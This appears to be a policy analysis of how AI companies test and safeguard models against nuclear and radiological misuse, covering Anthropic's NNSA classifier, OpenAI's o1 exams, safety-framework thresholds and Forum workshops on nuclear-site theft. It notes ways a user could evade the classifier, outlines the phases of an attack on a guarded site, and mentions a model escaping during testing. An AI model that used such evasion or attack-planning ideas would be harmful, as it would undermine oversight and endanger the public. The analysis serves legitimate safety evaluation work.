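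Anthropic corrected these errors by reviewing many flagged conversations together, a step called hierarchical summarisation. A question about a country's uranium may look suspicious on its own, but when dozens of people ask similar questions in the week of an air strike, they are evidently reading the news.

If such a step cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the real cases, the 1,000 false alarms in the example of a million conversations would fall to 10 and the 9.5 catches to about 9. Nearly half the remaining flags would then be real. Anthropic hasn't published the actual rates. The step could also miss real cases, because a person with bad intentions who asked during a busy news week might look like another news reader.

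The classifier also caught some prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know about the classifier. In one respect this is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, which are easier to catch. Someone trying to build a weapon would more likely split the project into ordinary engineering questions and leave out the word "nuclear". Anthropic did not say how many of the red-teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

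Anthropic initially monitored only part of its traffic, which lowers the chance of catching any single conversation. If the classifier checked a random 10 per cent of conversations, it would catch a given concerning one about 9.5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.948). But a serious project would take many conversations, and the chance of catching at least one out of 20 would be about 86 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.0948)²⁰). This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. They may not be, because a user who found a phrasing that the classifier missed would keep using it.

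### Khlaaf's objections and Anthropic's reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticised the project in WIRED in October 2025. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result would more likely mean that the model lacked the data, and would not show that NNSA had asked the right questions. She thought a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate and far from what nuclear safeguarding means in law and engineering. She also saw no scientific support for the idea that Claude would develop nuclear abilities without further training, and questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive nuclear data.

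Anthropic disagreed. A spokesperson told WIRED that much of the company's safety work goes into building systems that can identify and reduce future risks, and gave the classifier as an example.

Khlaaf is right that finding nothing doesn't show a test was thorough. But for measuring uplift, it is a real and welcome finding that a model lacks the data, because it can't pass on what it doesn't have. Her criticism is more damaging if the indicators came from Claude's correct answers. If they came mainly from NNSA's knowledge of what weapons programmes need, they could be good even if Claude lacked the data. Anthropic wrote only that red-teaming had "informed" the list, which fits either account. Khlaaf also assumed what the tests found, though their results are secret.

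The dispute about safeguards is partly over what the word means. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the aim of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology. AI companies use the word for any protection against misuse. The classifier is also meant to detect misuse early, but it monitors only conversations with Claude, so it would miss a group that stole uranium without using Claude. Nuclear safeguards are also expected to include outside inspection. NNSA checked Anthropic's labels on synthetic prompts, but no outside body has reported checking how the classifier performs on real conversations.

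Her worry about data access applies less to this project than to one in which a company trains a model on secret data, because NNSA wrote a list that it could share and the government kept the secret data.

Khlaaf has criticised other Anthropic claims on similar grounds. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that the company had given no false-positive rates for its computer security tools and had not compared them with existing ones, and that outside experts could not check its claims. Anthropic did better with the nuclear classifier, publishing a false-positive figure and having a government agency check the labels. But it did not compare the classifier with a simpler method, such as a list of suspicious keywords, which might have caught many of the same prompts. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the year of cooperation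 added.

Anthropic's reply about future risks answers the objection that Claude may be harmless today, but not another of Khlaaf's complaints, reported in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that the company has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected current harms. The article's examples of current misuse include fraud, malware and the theft of Mexican government data. Still, the classifier seems to have been fairly cheap, and a company can work on fraud at the same time.

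### Other developers and the dispute with Washington

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped that any developer could build something similar with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced using the tool. Some may have built their own filters or adopted parts of Anthropic's without saying so, since a company gains little by describing its filters to people who want to avoid them.

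Another developer using the method would still have to measure false alarms again, because its users would write differently from Claude's, and it would want NNSA to check its labels. The method does not help with freely downloadable models.

The partnership ran into trouble in 2026. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government had used mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

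The order was about using Claude, which NNSA has to do to test it. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not say whether the nuclear tests would continue, and NNSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of the review. The dispute was still affecting other agencies in June, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

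The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so it could keep working without NNSA. Keeping it up to date would be harder, because Anthropic would have nobody with access to Restricted Data to add indicators or check new labels. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was recruiting analysts in July 2026 to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts can study users' behaviour and public sources, but they can't replace NNSA on weapon design unless the government gives them access to classified information.

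### Why a good classifier does not measure what Claude knows

The 96 per cent figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations by whether they resemble weapons work. News reports often put it next to descriptions of NNSA's tests, which makes it easy to mistake for a result of those tests. The classifier could sort conversations equally well if Claude knew nothing about nuclear weapons.

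Conversely, Anthropic could train a new Claude that knew far more about weapon design, keep the same classifier, and get the same score on the same 300 prompts, even though each missed conversation would do more harm.

The classifier's benefit therefore depends on how much uplift Claude would give without it, which nobody has published. Suppose that Claude without the classifier would raise a group's chance of building a weapon by 10 percentage points, and that Anthropic catches 94.8 per cent of such groups in time to cut them off. The average uplift would then fall to about half a point (10 × 0.052), though a group that stole the model and ran it without the classifier would still get the full 10 points. If Claude would give no uplift even without the classifier, the classifier's only effects are false alarms.

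## How OpenAI and other companies test nuclear knowledge without secret data

Anthropic left its nuclear tests to NNSA and has not published the results. OpenAI wrote its own tests from public information and published some results. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) describes in detail the tests of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could assess only some steps of weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

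o1 is an old model now, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out 21 months after the one for o1. The o1 scores are therefore no guide to what current models know. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a later nuclear result in as much detail, and the tests would have the same weaknesses with a newer model.

### Two exams and 42 conversations

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two multiple-choice exams for OpenAI. The longer one covers nuclear engineering, mostly subjects that matter for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of material. The shorter one is harder and requires expert knowledge, practical know-how and extra calculations. OpenAI also asked specialists to talk to the model.

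| Test | Set-up | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | 20 per cent better than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model |
| Expert knowledge | 87 harder multiple-choice questions | 70 per cent correct |
| Expert conversations | Nine specialists, 42 conversations | 32 rated Low risk, 10 rated Medium |

OpenAI did not specify whether "20 per cent" meant percentage points or a relative increase. If GPT-4o answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, for example, o1 would have scored 80 per cent under the first meaning and 72 per cent under the second. On the harder exam, an early version called o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o, and the full o1 did about as well as o1-preview.

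OpenAI gave the harder exam to the finished o1 and to a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The two scored about the same, so refusal training did not stop o1 from answering exam questions on subjects such as sabotage. This may be because multiple-choice questions resemble homework.

A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government. They took a quiz on the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), then tried to get help with a radiological or nuclear weapon from a version of the model without refusals. They rated four of their conversations High. OpenAI sent those four to additional experts, who lowered each rating to Medium or Low.

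Only conversations rated High or above got a second opinion, so nobody checked whether a specialist had wrongly rated a conversation Low. OpenAI could have asked a second expert to rate a random sample of the Low conversations too. The four changed ratings also show how hard the grading was, because in nearly one conversation in ten, a specialist at first thought o1 had given seriously dangerous help and others disagreed.

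OpenAI gave o1 a final rating of Low because the finished model refused every prompt that had earned a Medium or High rating. The Low rating would not apply if someone stole o1 and removed the refusals, because they would then have the version that the specialists rated Medium in about a quarter of their conversations.

The same system card covers biology in much more depth. OpenAI described ten biological and chemical tests and three nuclear ones. Forty-six biology experts made thousands of comparisons between the models' answers and those of human experts. Six biologists also spent a week answering questions with o1's help, and all of them found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offers. OpenAI described no human or search-engine baseline for the nuclear tests.

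The next system cards are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rates o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, Medium for CBRN before safety measures. Because this one rating covers four kinds of weapon, it doesn't show whether o3-mini knew more than o1 about nuclear weapons or only about biological ones. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a system that searches the web, so testing it measures its ability to look things up as well as what it knows. The score is closer to what a real user would get but harder to compare with o1's.

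### What a score of 70 per cent can show

A score of 70 per cent on 87 questions means 61 correct answers. If these questions are a fair sample of those Hecla might have asked, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A model that scored 75 per cent might therefore be no better than o1 at answering such questions.

Some of the 61 answers were probably lucky guesses. OpenAI did not say how many options each question had. If there were four, a model that knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest would score on average:

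score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 0.70 gives k = 0.60, so o1 would have known about 60 per cent of the answers.

The exam also mixes subjects. OpenAI said it had nine topics but listed ten, of which only enrichment and improvised nuclear devices are specifically about nuclear bombs. The others include radiation exposure, devices that spread radioactive material, sabotage, obtaining radioactive sources and getting past detectors. If Hecla divided the questions evenly, about 17 of the 87 concern bombs, and a score on those alone would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Two models could both score 70 per cent even if one was good on radioactive sources in hospitals and the other on bomb physics. OpenAI could have published a score for each topic without giving away any answers.

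It would also help to know how people score on the exam. On a biology exam about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the median expert scored 42 per cent. On another, about practical know-how, the median expert scored 57 per cent and the experts' consensus answers scored 80. If nuclear specialists perform similarly on their exam, o1's 70 per cent might put it above most of them but below a team of them. However, a good graduate student with a textbook might also score 70 per cent.

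Even with human scores for comparison, the exam would not measure uplift. Suppose a physics graduate scores 65 per cent with a search engine and 75 per cent with both the search engine and o1. If the graduate has no fissile material, o1's help adds nothing to the chance of a bomb. It may add to the chance of a radiological attack if the graduate has a stolen radioactive source, but the ten-point gain doesn't measure how much.

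Small differences in score can also matter more than they seem to. Suppose a project requires 20 decisions, and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time would get all 20 right less than once in a thousand attempts (0.70²⁰ ≈ 0.0008), while one who is right 95 per cent of the time would do so in more than a third of attempts (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real builders can check their work and try again, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but a new model's rise from 70 to 95 per cent would still be more than a modest improvement.

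An exam also supplies the questions and a list of possible answers, whereas in a real project someone has to notice that a decision is needed. A score based only on correct answers treats an invented answer the same as "I don't know", although the invented one could set a builder back by months. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports accuracy and invented answers separately for its general fact quizzes, but the published o1 nuclear scores do not.

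A low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. Once a model does well, OpenAI needs a test that resembles the actual work, and for weapon design such a test soon requires secret information.

### From tracked risk to research subject

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in a single category with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN). It had separate categories for hacking, persuasion and the ability of models to act on their own.

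OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved nuclear and radiological risk out of the category it had shared with biological and chemical weapons and made it one of five "Research Categories". OpenAI uses these for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Biological and chemical weapons remained a "Tracked Category", along with hacking and AI self-improvement.

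OpenAI based its five criteria partly on a framework from Meta. It did not publish a verdict on nuclear risk for each criterion, so the last two columns below are an interpretation.

| Criterion | What it requires | Nuclear bomb | Radiological weapon or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the model to severe harm | Yes, if the group can get material | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Only partly, without secret data | Mostly |
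| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Unlikely for most devices, possible for a reactor |
| Net new | The same people could not do it with the tools of about 2021 | Disputed | Doubtful for simple devices |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that comes at once or that nobody can undo | Yes | Yes |

The date in the "net new" criterion fixes the baseline at about 2021, so it does not rise with each new chatbot.

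OpenAI said it made the change mainly because measurement is difficult. It wrote that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon takes much more expertise, which is classified. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. It concluded that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It planned to prioritise nuclear risks in its research because it thought they were probably much more severe than radiological ones.

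OpenAI tests every major new model in each tracked category against two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to publish the test results.

For a research category, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might occur, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It defines the nuclear danger as a model significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, while the people involved remain undetected. If a model could do this, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it does not set High and Critical levels for nuclear ability, and it makes no firm promise to publish results. That may be why scores like o1's have become hard to find.

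OpenAI said that, despite the change, it still builds safeguards against dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that criticised other parts of the policy, approved of the research categories as an addition to the main ones. Nuclear risk, however, had been moved down from a main category to a research category.

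### Is the lower rank justified?

The best argument for the lower rank is that OpenAI can do more good by spending its effort elsewhere. Expert testers are scarce, and if material is the main obstacle to a nuclear bomb, working on nuclear exams leaves them less time to design tests in fields where advice matters more.

A formal nuclear threshold might also do little, because OpenAI could not tell from unclassified tests whether a model had crossed it. Treating a passing score on the public exams as proof of danger would flag every good model, while treating a lack of proof as reassurance would never flag any. On this view, it is more honest to admit that the tests aren't good enough yet and to work with the government on improving them.

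OpenAI's difficulty measuring nuclear risk doesn't make the risk smaller. The government can do the measurements that OpenAI can't, and NNSA had been testing Claude for a year when OpenAI revised its framework. OpenAI had a similar opportunity. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* quoted the company as expecting the partnership to lead to safety work on all CBRN risks. OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos on whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It could have kept nuclear risk among its tracked categories and asked the laboratories to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Moving nuclear risk to research made such help less urgent.

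OpenAI also seems to apply a stricter standard of measurement to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Its biology tests also use exams and expert opinions as proxies, and they stop well short of making a pathogen. The difference is one of degree, since biology has more outside experts who can judge the answers.

The reply is strongest for the risks that involve few secrets. Hecla wrote questions about sabotage and stolen radioactive sources without any classified data, so secrecy is a weak reason for not tracking those risks. OpenAI could answer, probably rightly, that most radiological weapons would kill too few people to count as severe under its definition, but that doesn't apply to a large attack on a reactor. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at around $200 billion, roughly OpenAI's threshold for severe damage.

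Nuclear bombs and most radiological weapons fail OpenAI's criteria for different reasons, which the joint category hides. The bombs are severe enough but hard to test for, while the radiological weapons are easier to test for but not severe enough. Serious sabotage of a reactor may be both severe and reasonably testable, and OpenAI gave no reason for leaving it untracked.

On balance, the lower rank for weapon design is defensible as long as OpenAI has to do the testing alone, but it would be hard to justify if the national laboratories were willing to do it.

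### OpenAI's legal framework has no nuclear tier

Laws that list all four CBRN weapons have since forced OpenAI to put nuclear risk back into one of its documents. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy explaining how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to assess the risk of CBRN attacks and accidents. The framework uses California's threshold for harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), which is far lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A radiological weapon that contaminated a business district might well meet California's threshold.

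OpenAI then sorts CBRN risk into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help.
- **Tier 2:** it gives beginners meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats.
- **Tier 3:** it helps an expert develop a very dangerous new kind of threat, or carries out the full production of a biological threat without human help.

A model that gave a small group serious help with a nuclear bomb would fit none of these tiers well. It would be too dangerous for Tier 1, and Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI might place it in Tier 3 as a new kind of threat, but the example for that tier is a biological agent, and a crude nuclear bomb is an old idea. OpenAI repeated its earlier explanation about secrecy and material, and said it would continue to research nuclear and radiological risks.

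The laws led OpenAI to name nuclear risk but not to set a nuclear threshold. A regulator who wanted one would have to ask for it specifically.

OpenAI may change the ranking again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The reasons given were a new model's hacking ability and another model's escape during testing, so the revision may not affect nuclear risk.

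### How Anthropic's nuclear wording disappeared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. The October 2024 version had a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from the time, quotes it in full. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. Anthropic assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, and compared the model with what was online in 2023.

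This wording covered nuclear weapons and, because it included "obtaining", theft as well. But a year is very little time for beginners to build a nuclear bomb, so a model was likely to reach the threshold through biology first.

Anthropic added a CBRN threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). This threshold suited nuclear risk much better, because states are the most likely to benefit from a model's advice on nuclear weapons.

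Neither threshold covers nuclear weapons any longer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its weapons thresholds are now called CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, describes them the same way. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks company policies, describes a further change in May, which Anthropic called a clarification. CB-2 had covered help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now applies if a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel biological or chemical weapon.

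Anthropic does not explain in the change log why it removed nuclear and radiological weapons. It may have decided that the new names better described what it was already doing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the safeguards Anthropic built under the old policy were primarily about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also could not judge for itself whether a model had crossed a nuclear threshold, because NNSA withheld the detailed results.

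Anthropic can keep running its nuclear classifier and working with NNSA without a threshold. But the old policy committed it to stronger safeguards if a model gave enough help with a nuclear weapon, and the new thresholds don't.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a framework in 2025, and none of them set a separate threshold for nuclear weapons either. The table shows how those frameworks and the latest OpenAI and Anthropic policies described above treat nuclear weapons.

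| Company | Are nuclear weapons named? | Separate nuclear threshold? | Nuclear results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as a research category and within CBRN | No | Yes, for o1 in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Not in CB-1 or CB-2 | No | Only the accuracy of its classifier |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, within CBRN | No, one for all CBRN weapons | No separate score known |
| Meta | No, only chemical and biological weapons | No | None known |
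| xAI | Covered as weapons of mass destruction | No | None known |

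## The 2025 workshops that moved attention from bomb design to guarded sites

Companies that test their own models for nuclear risk soon reach questions about weapon design that only people with clearances can grade. In 2025, AI developers and nuclear security experts met to look for tests that avoid this problem. They asked whether a model could help someone get past security at a nuclear site, which a tester can study without knowing how to design a bomb.

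The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of large AI developers, funded the meetings and organised them with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Vienna Center is a research organisation that the Austrian foreign ministry and an American institute founded in 2010. The series led to a report by Lackner and Kara in December 2025 and a shorter research update by the Forum in January 2026.

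### Who met, and what they left out

The two organisations held virtual meetings in July and October 2025 and consulted experts individually and in groups. In December, the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion. The panel's speakers came from the Forum, the Austrian Institute of Technology, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both December events followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

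In the virtual meetings and consultations, the organisers asked which abilities of AI models would most help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. They also asked what makes nuclear sites different from other infrastructure when assessing such risks. Finally, they asked which protective measures would work best, and whether AI developers or the nuclear industry could put them in place.

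The workshops covered only attacks with very serious consequences. They left out both weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear plants use and the strong radioactive sources found outside the nuclear industry. Lackner and Kara acknowledged that the same reasoning applies to places that hold such sources, but wanted to keep the project small. Their report is therefore little help with most radiological weapons.

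Lackner and Kara described their paper as independent research. Lackner works at the Vienna Center and used to be a nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kara appeared on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager, so one of the two authors worked for the funder. That connection matters because they concluded that most of the work should fall on the nuclear sector, which suits the Forum's members. The Forum was more cautious in its own update, where it said it was uncertain which industry was best placed to act.

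### Testing for theft instead of bomb design

Lackner and Kara agreed with the scholars who think the main obstacle for terrorists is obtaining nuclear material, so they wanted to know whether a model helps a group get past the security protecting that material. The Frontier Model Forum described this as looking at issues "upstream from weapons development".

Both papers were mainly about the theft of Category I material. An international treaty on protecting nuclear material defines this as at least 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Unirradiated roughly means that the material has not become dangerously radioactive in a reactor. Governments use these amounts to decide what to guard most strictly, and they are not estimates of how much a bomb needs.

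Sabotage has no such fixed definition. The experts worried about attacks with "unacceptable radiological consequences", a level that each country sets for itself. Lackner and Kara explained that it usually means enough radiation to harm people outside the site. A developer whose model is available in a hundred countries would have to choose its own level.

Shifting attention from bomb design to guarded sites does not remove the secrecy problem entirely. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that much of the information about security arrangements and realistic threats is also sensitive or classified. Without that information, a developer can't easily design a good test or decide which results are worrying.

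Site secrets should still be easier to work around than weapon secrets. A realistic made-up bomb design might reveal a real secret, because the physics is the same everywhere, but a made-up nuclear plant need not resemble any real one. A tester could write the public documents that an imaginary plant would produce, leaving out 50 details for volunteers to work out. If volunteers with ordinary software worked out 10 of them and volunteers with a chatbot worked out 18, the chatbot would have raised the success rate at this task from 20 to 36 per cent. The test would need no classified information, but it would not measure the chatbot's uplift for a real attack, since knowing more about a plant is only part of getting into it.

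The Forum said it might develop shared tests that avoid sensitive and classified information. It does not appear to have published one yet.

### Several barriers at once

To judge whether a model helps an attacker, a tester has to know what defences the attacker faces. The Frontier Model Forum summarised the two basic principles of nuclear security for AI developers. Defence in depth means putting several independent physical and digital barriers around a target, so that no single failure lets an attacker through. The graded approach means giving the strictest protection to the most sensitive targets, such as weapons-usable material. Sites also try to keep attackers from learning enough to plan an attack. If one happens anyway, they try to detect it and slow it down until help arrives.

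Defence in depth affects which kinds of AI help are worth testing for. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of four independent barriers:

| Help from the model | Chance of getting past all four |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% (0.2⁴) |
| Perfect help with one barrier | 0.8% (0.2³) |
| Doubles the chance at every barrier | 2.56% (0.4⁴) |

In this example, moderate help with everything is more dangerous than perfect help with one thing. A company that tested only one skill, such as hacking, could therefore underestimate how dangerous its model is. Real barriers are not fully independent, so a model that found a weakness shared by several of them would do more harm than the table shows.

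The graded approach limits what an attacker gains by looking for an easy target, because the least protected sites should also hold the least dangerous material. This depends on every country grading its sites well. Lackner and Kara noted that countries differ in their capacity for security measures, so help with choosing a target may be most useful to an attacker where protection is uneven.

### Where in an attack a model might help

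Lackner and Kara divided an attack into three phases:

| Phase | What the attacker does | General kind of help from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Chooses a site | Combining public information |
| Planning and skill building | Makes a detailed plan and acquires the skills for it | Supplying specialist knowledge and improving the plan |
| Execution | Carries out the attack | Support with hacking and deception |

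The experts generally agreed that models would help most in the first two phases. They thought a model was more likely to help someone choose a weak target and speed up the planning than to come up with a new kind of attack. At the most dangerous sites, an attacker would probably still have to get inside, which a model can't do.

Their main worry was that a model can read a huge number of public documents and draw conclusions from them. Nuclear operators publish a lot, partly because regulators and courts require it. People once had to request many of these documents and go through them by hand. Lackner and Kara thought most attackers couldn't make use of so much technical detail without a machine.

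The December panel said that nuclear sites differ from other infrastructure partly in how much information about them is public. Because the industry publishes so much, even a general skill at combining documents can be unusually useful against it.

Nuclear operators could respond by publishing less, and Lackner and Kara suggested that governments may need to discuss how much openness is wise. But people who live near a plant have good reason to read its safety and environmental reviews, and documents already online would be hard to withdraw.

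### How much of this help is new?

Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also search large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara reported this as an open question. The Frontier Model Forum likewise expected AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones. Both papers record what informed people expected in 2025, and neither describes a test of a model.

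The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft without AI, 4 per cent with last year's model and 5 per cent with this year's. The new model adds one percentage point over last year's, which its developer could reasonably call a small uplift. The developer may care most about that increase when deciding whether to release the model, but a nuclear plant has to prepare for the full 5 per cent risk, up from 1 per cent without AI.

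The experts' doubts may also be out of date. After the workshops, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, as Hersman (2026) recounted in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an essay on sharing information about AI threats. The restriction doesn't show that Mythos would help anyone rob a nuclear site, but it is a reason to repeat the discussion in light of current models. Lackner and Kara themselves expected that new abilities could bring new risks.

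### The overlap with hacking tests

If the dangerous skills are general, existing tests may already cover some of them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has a safety framework that lists advanced hacking as a key risk. A model that is good at breaking into computer networks might also be good at breaking into a nuclear operator's.

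A hacking test would still miss a lot, because nuclear sites disconnect critical control systems from outside networks and have physical barriers. It also doesn't show whether a model can choose a target or combine a physical attack with a digital one. A company would need a broader test of attack planning, which could also be used for dams and chemical plants.

The Frontier Model Forum went further and suggested that it might be better to focus on testing the defences of nuclear sites than on testing AI models. This makes sense for weaknesses that a guard or engineer can fix. But a site can't rehearse against an attacker with AI help without knowing how much the AI helps, so its exercises would need results from model tests.

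Hersman argued that measures designed for hacking will not deal with other serious kinds of misuse, and that knowledge of what attackers want is confined to classified systems. Her argument is a reason not to rely on hacking tests alone, but it gives little support to making nuclear risk the next priority, because her main example of the next danger was biology. It does support bringing in specialists who know which scenarios are realistic, even if the test itself is general.

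### Why most of the work would fall on the nuclear sector

Lackner and Kara wanted both industries to share responsibility but expected the nuclear sector to carry most of it. Nuclear sites vary widely and keep their security arrangements secret, so no AI company could design safeguards against every possible attack. Users can also easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, and some developers may not add any.

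The workshops still left AI developers with the task of stopping models from working out sensitive information that a site has not published. The Frontier Model Forum mentioned removing certain information from a model's training data, or using classifiers like Anthropic's to flag suspicious requests. It called the first method an open research question. A model that can search the web might also find the removed information there. A classifier might wrongly flag ordinary questions about how a plant operates.

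The point about open-weight models is right, but it applies to biological weapons too, and companies still test for those. It shows that safeguards on a company's own chatbot will not be enough, but it doesn't show that tests are useless. If nuclear sites have to protect themselves, they need to know what the best freely available models can do. A company could then help by sharing a bad test result with nuclear regulators, even if no safeguard on its own model could solve the problem.

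Lackner and Kara recommended regular, informal and off-the-record meetings between the AI and nuclear industries, organised by civil society groups with links to both. The Vienna Center fits that description. They also advised nuclear sites to manage their data more carefully, plan for physical and digital attacks together, and prepare staff and suppliers for more convincing deception. Informal meetings would help people who barely know each other's fields, but they would not oblige any company to run a test. One suggestion at the December panel was to use government funding to enforce rules on making AI systems traceable and explainable.

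### Does this support a separate nuclear category?

The workshops weaken the case for a separate test of nuclear knowledge, at least for the risk from terrorists. If a group mainly needs help getting past guards, a general test of attack planning would be more useful than a physics test.

Such a test could still have a separate nuclear threshold. Suppose a model equally improves volunteers' plans against an imaginary warehouse and an imaginary store of Category I material. A developer might accept this for the warehouse but not for the nuclear store, because a bomb made from stolen plutonium could destroy much of a city. The definition of Category I would give the developer a precise outcome to set the threshold for, unlike the phrase "CBRN weapons".

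The approach also leaves out governments. A state that produces its own plutonium does not need to steal it from a guarded site, and it may be the user that gains most from a model's technical advice. A company that replaced its questions on weapon design with a test on theft would learn more about the risk from terrorists but nothing about the risk from states. Testing whether a model could help a state programme would still require people with access to weapon secrets.

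### What the Forum has published since

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a Forum group that aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and protective measures. The group covers radiological as well as nuclear threats, so it could take up the radioactive sources that the workshops left out.

In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed only one title on nuclear risk, the January update, alongside five issue briefs on biology. The Forum's July brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), again grouped nuclear risk with chemical, biological and radiological risks. According to the brief, most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. This matters for nuclear sites because many of their public documents are in the local language, and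 a test in English could miss how a model would interpret them.

The Forum's spending shows a similar order of priorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) described a second round of research grants, worth more than $5.2 million, on subjects including biosecurity, hacking, AI agents and synthetic content. An earlier grant had paid for a virology test with 322 questions. The report listed workstreams on biology, hacking, AI security and safety frameworks, but none on nuclear risk. The nuclear group did appear on the Forum's *Updates* page in June 2026, so the Forum had not dropped it.

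Some of the group's work may be private. The Forum warned that publications on nuclear threats could give attackers information or draw their attention to an idea, and said it would release material only after experts had reviewed it. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about their models' dangerous abilities, including those related to CBRN threats. Under that agreement, they could be exchanging results from testing their models for nuclear risk without publishing them.

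## Tests of how models advise on nuclear crises

Testing an AI model for nuclear risk can also include examining what it recommends when an official asks how to handle a crisis. The danger is that a government that already has nuclear weapons will use them on bad advice, which tests for uplift do not cover. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But their officials may still ask a model to summarise a situation or compare options, and the answer could influence what a leader hears.

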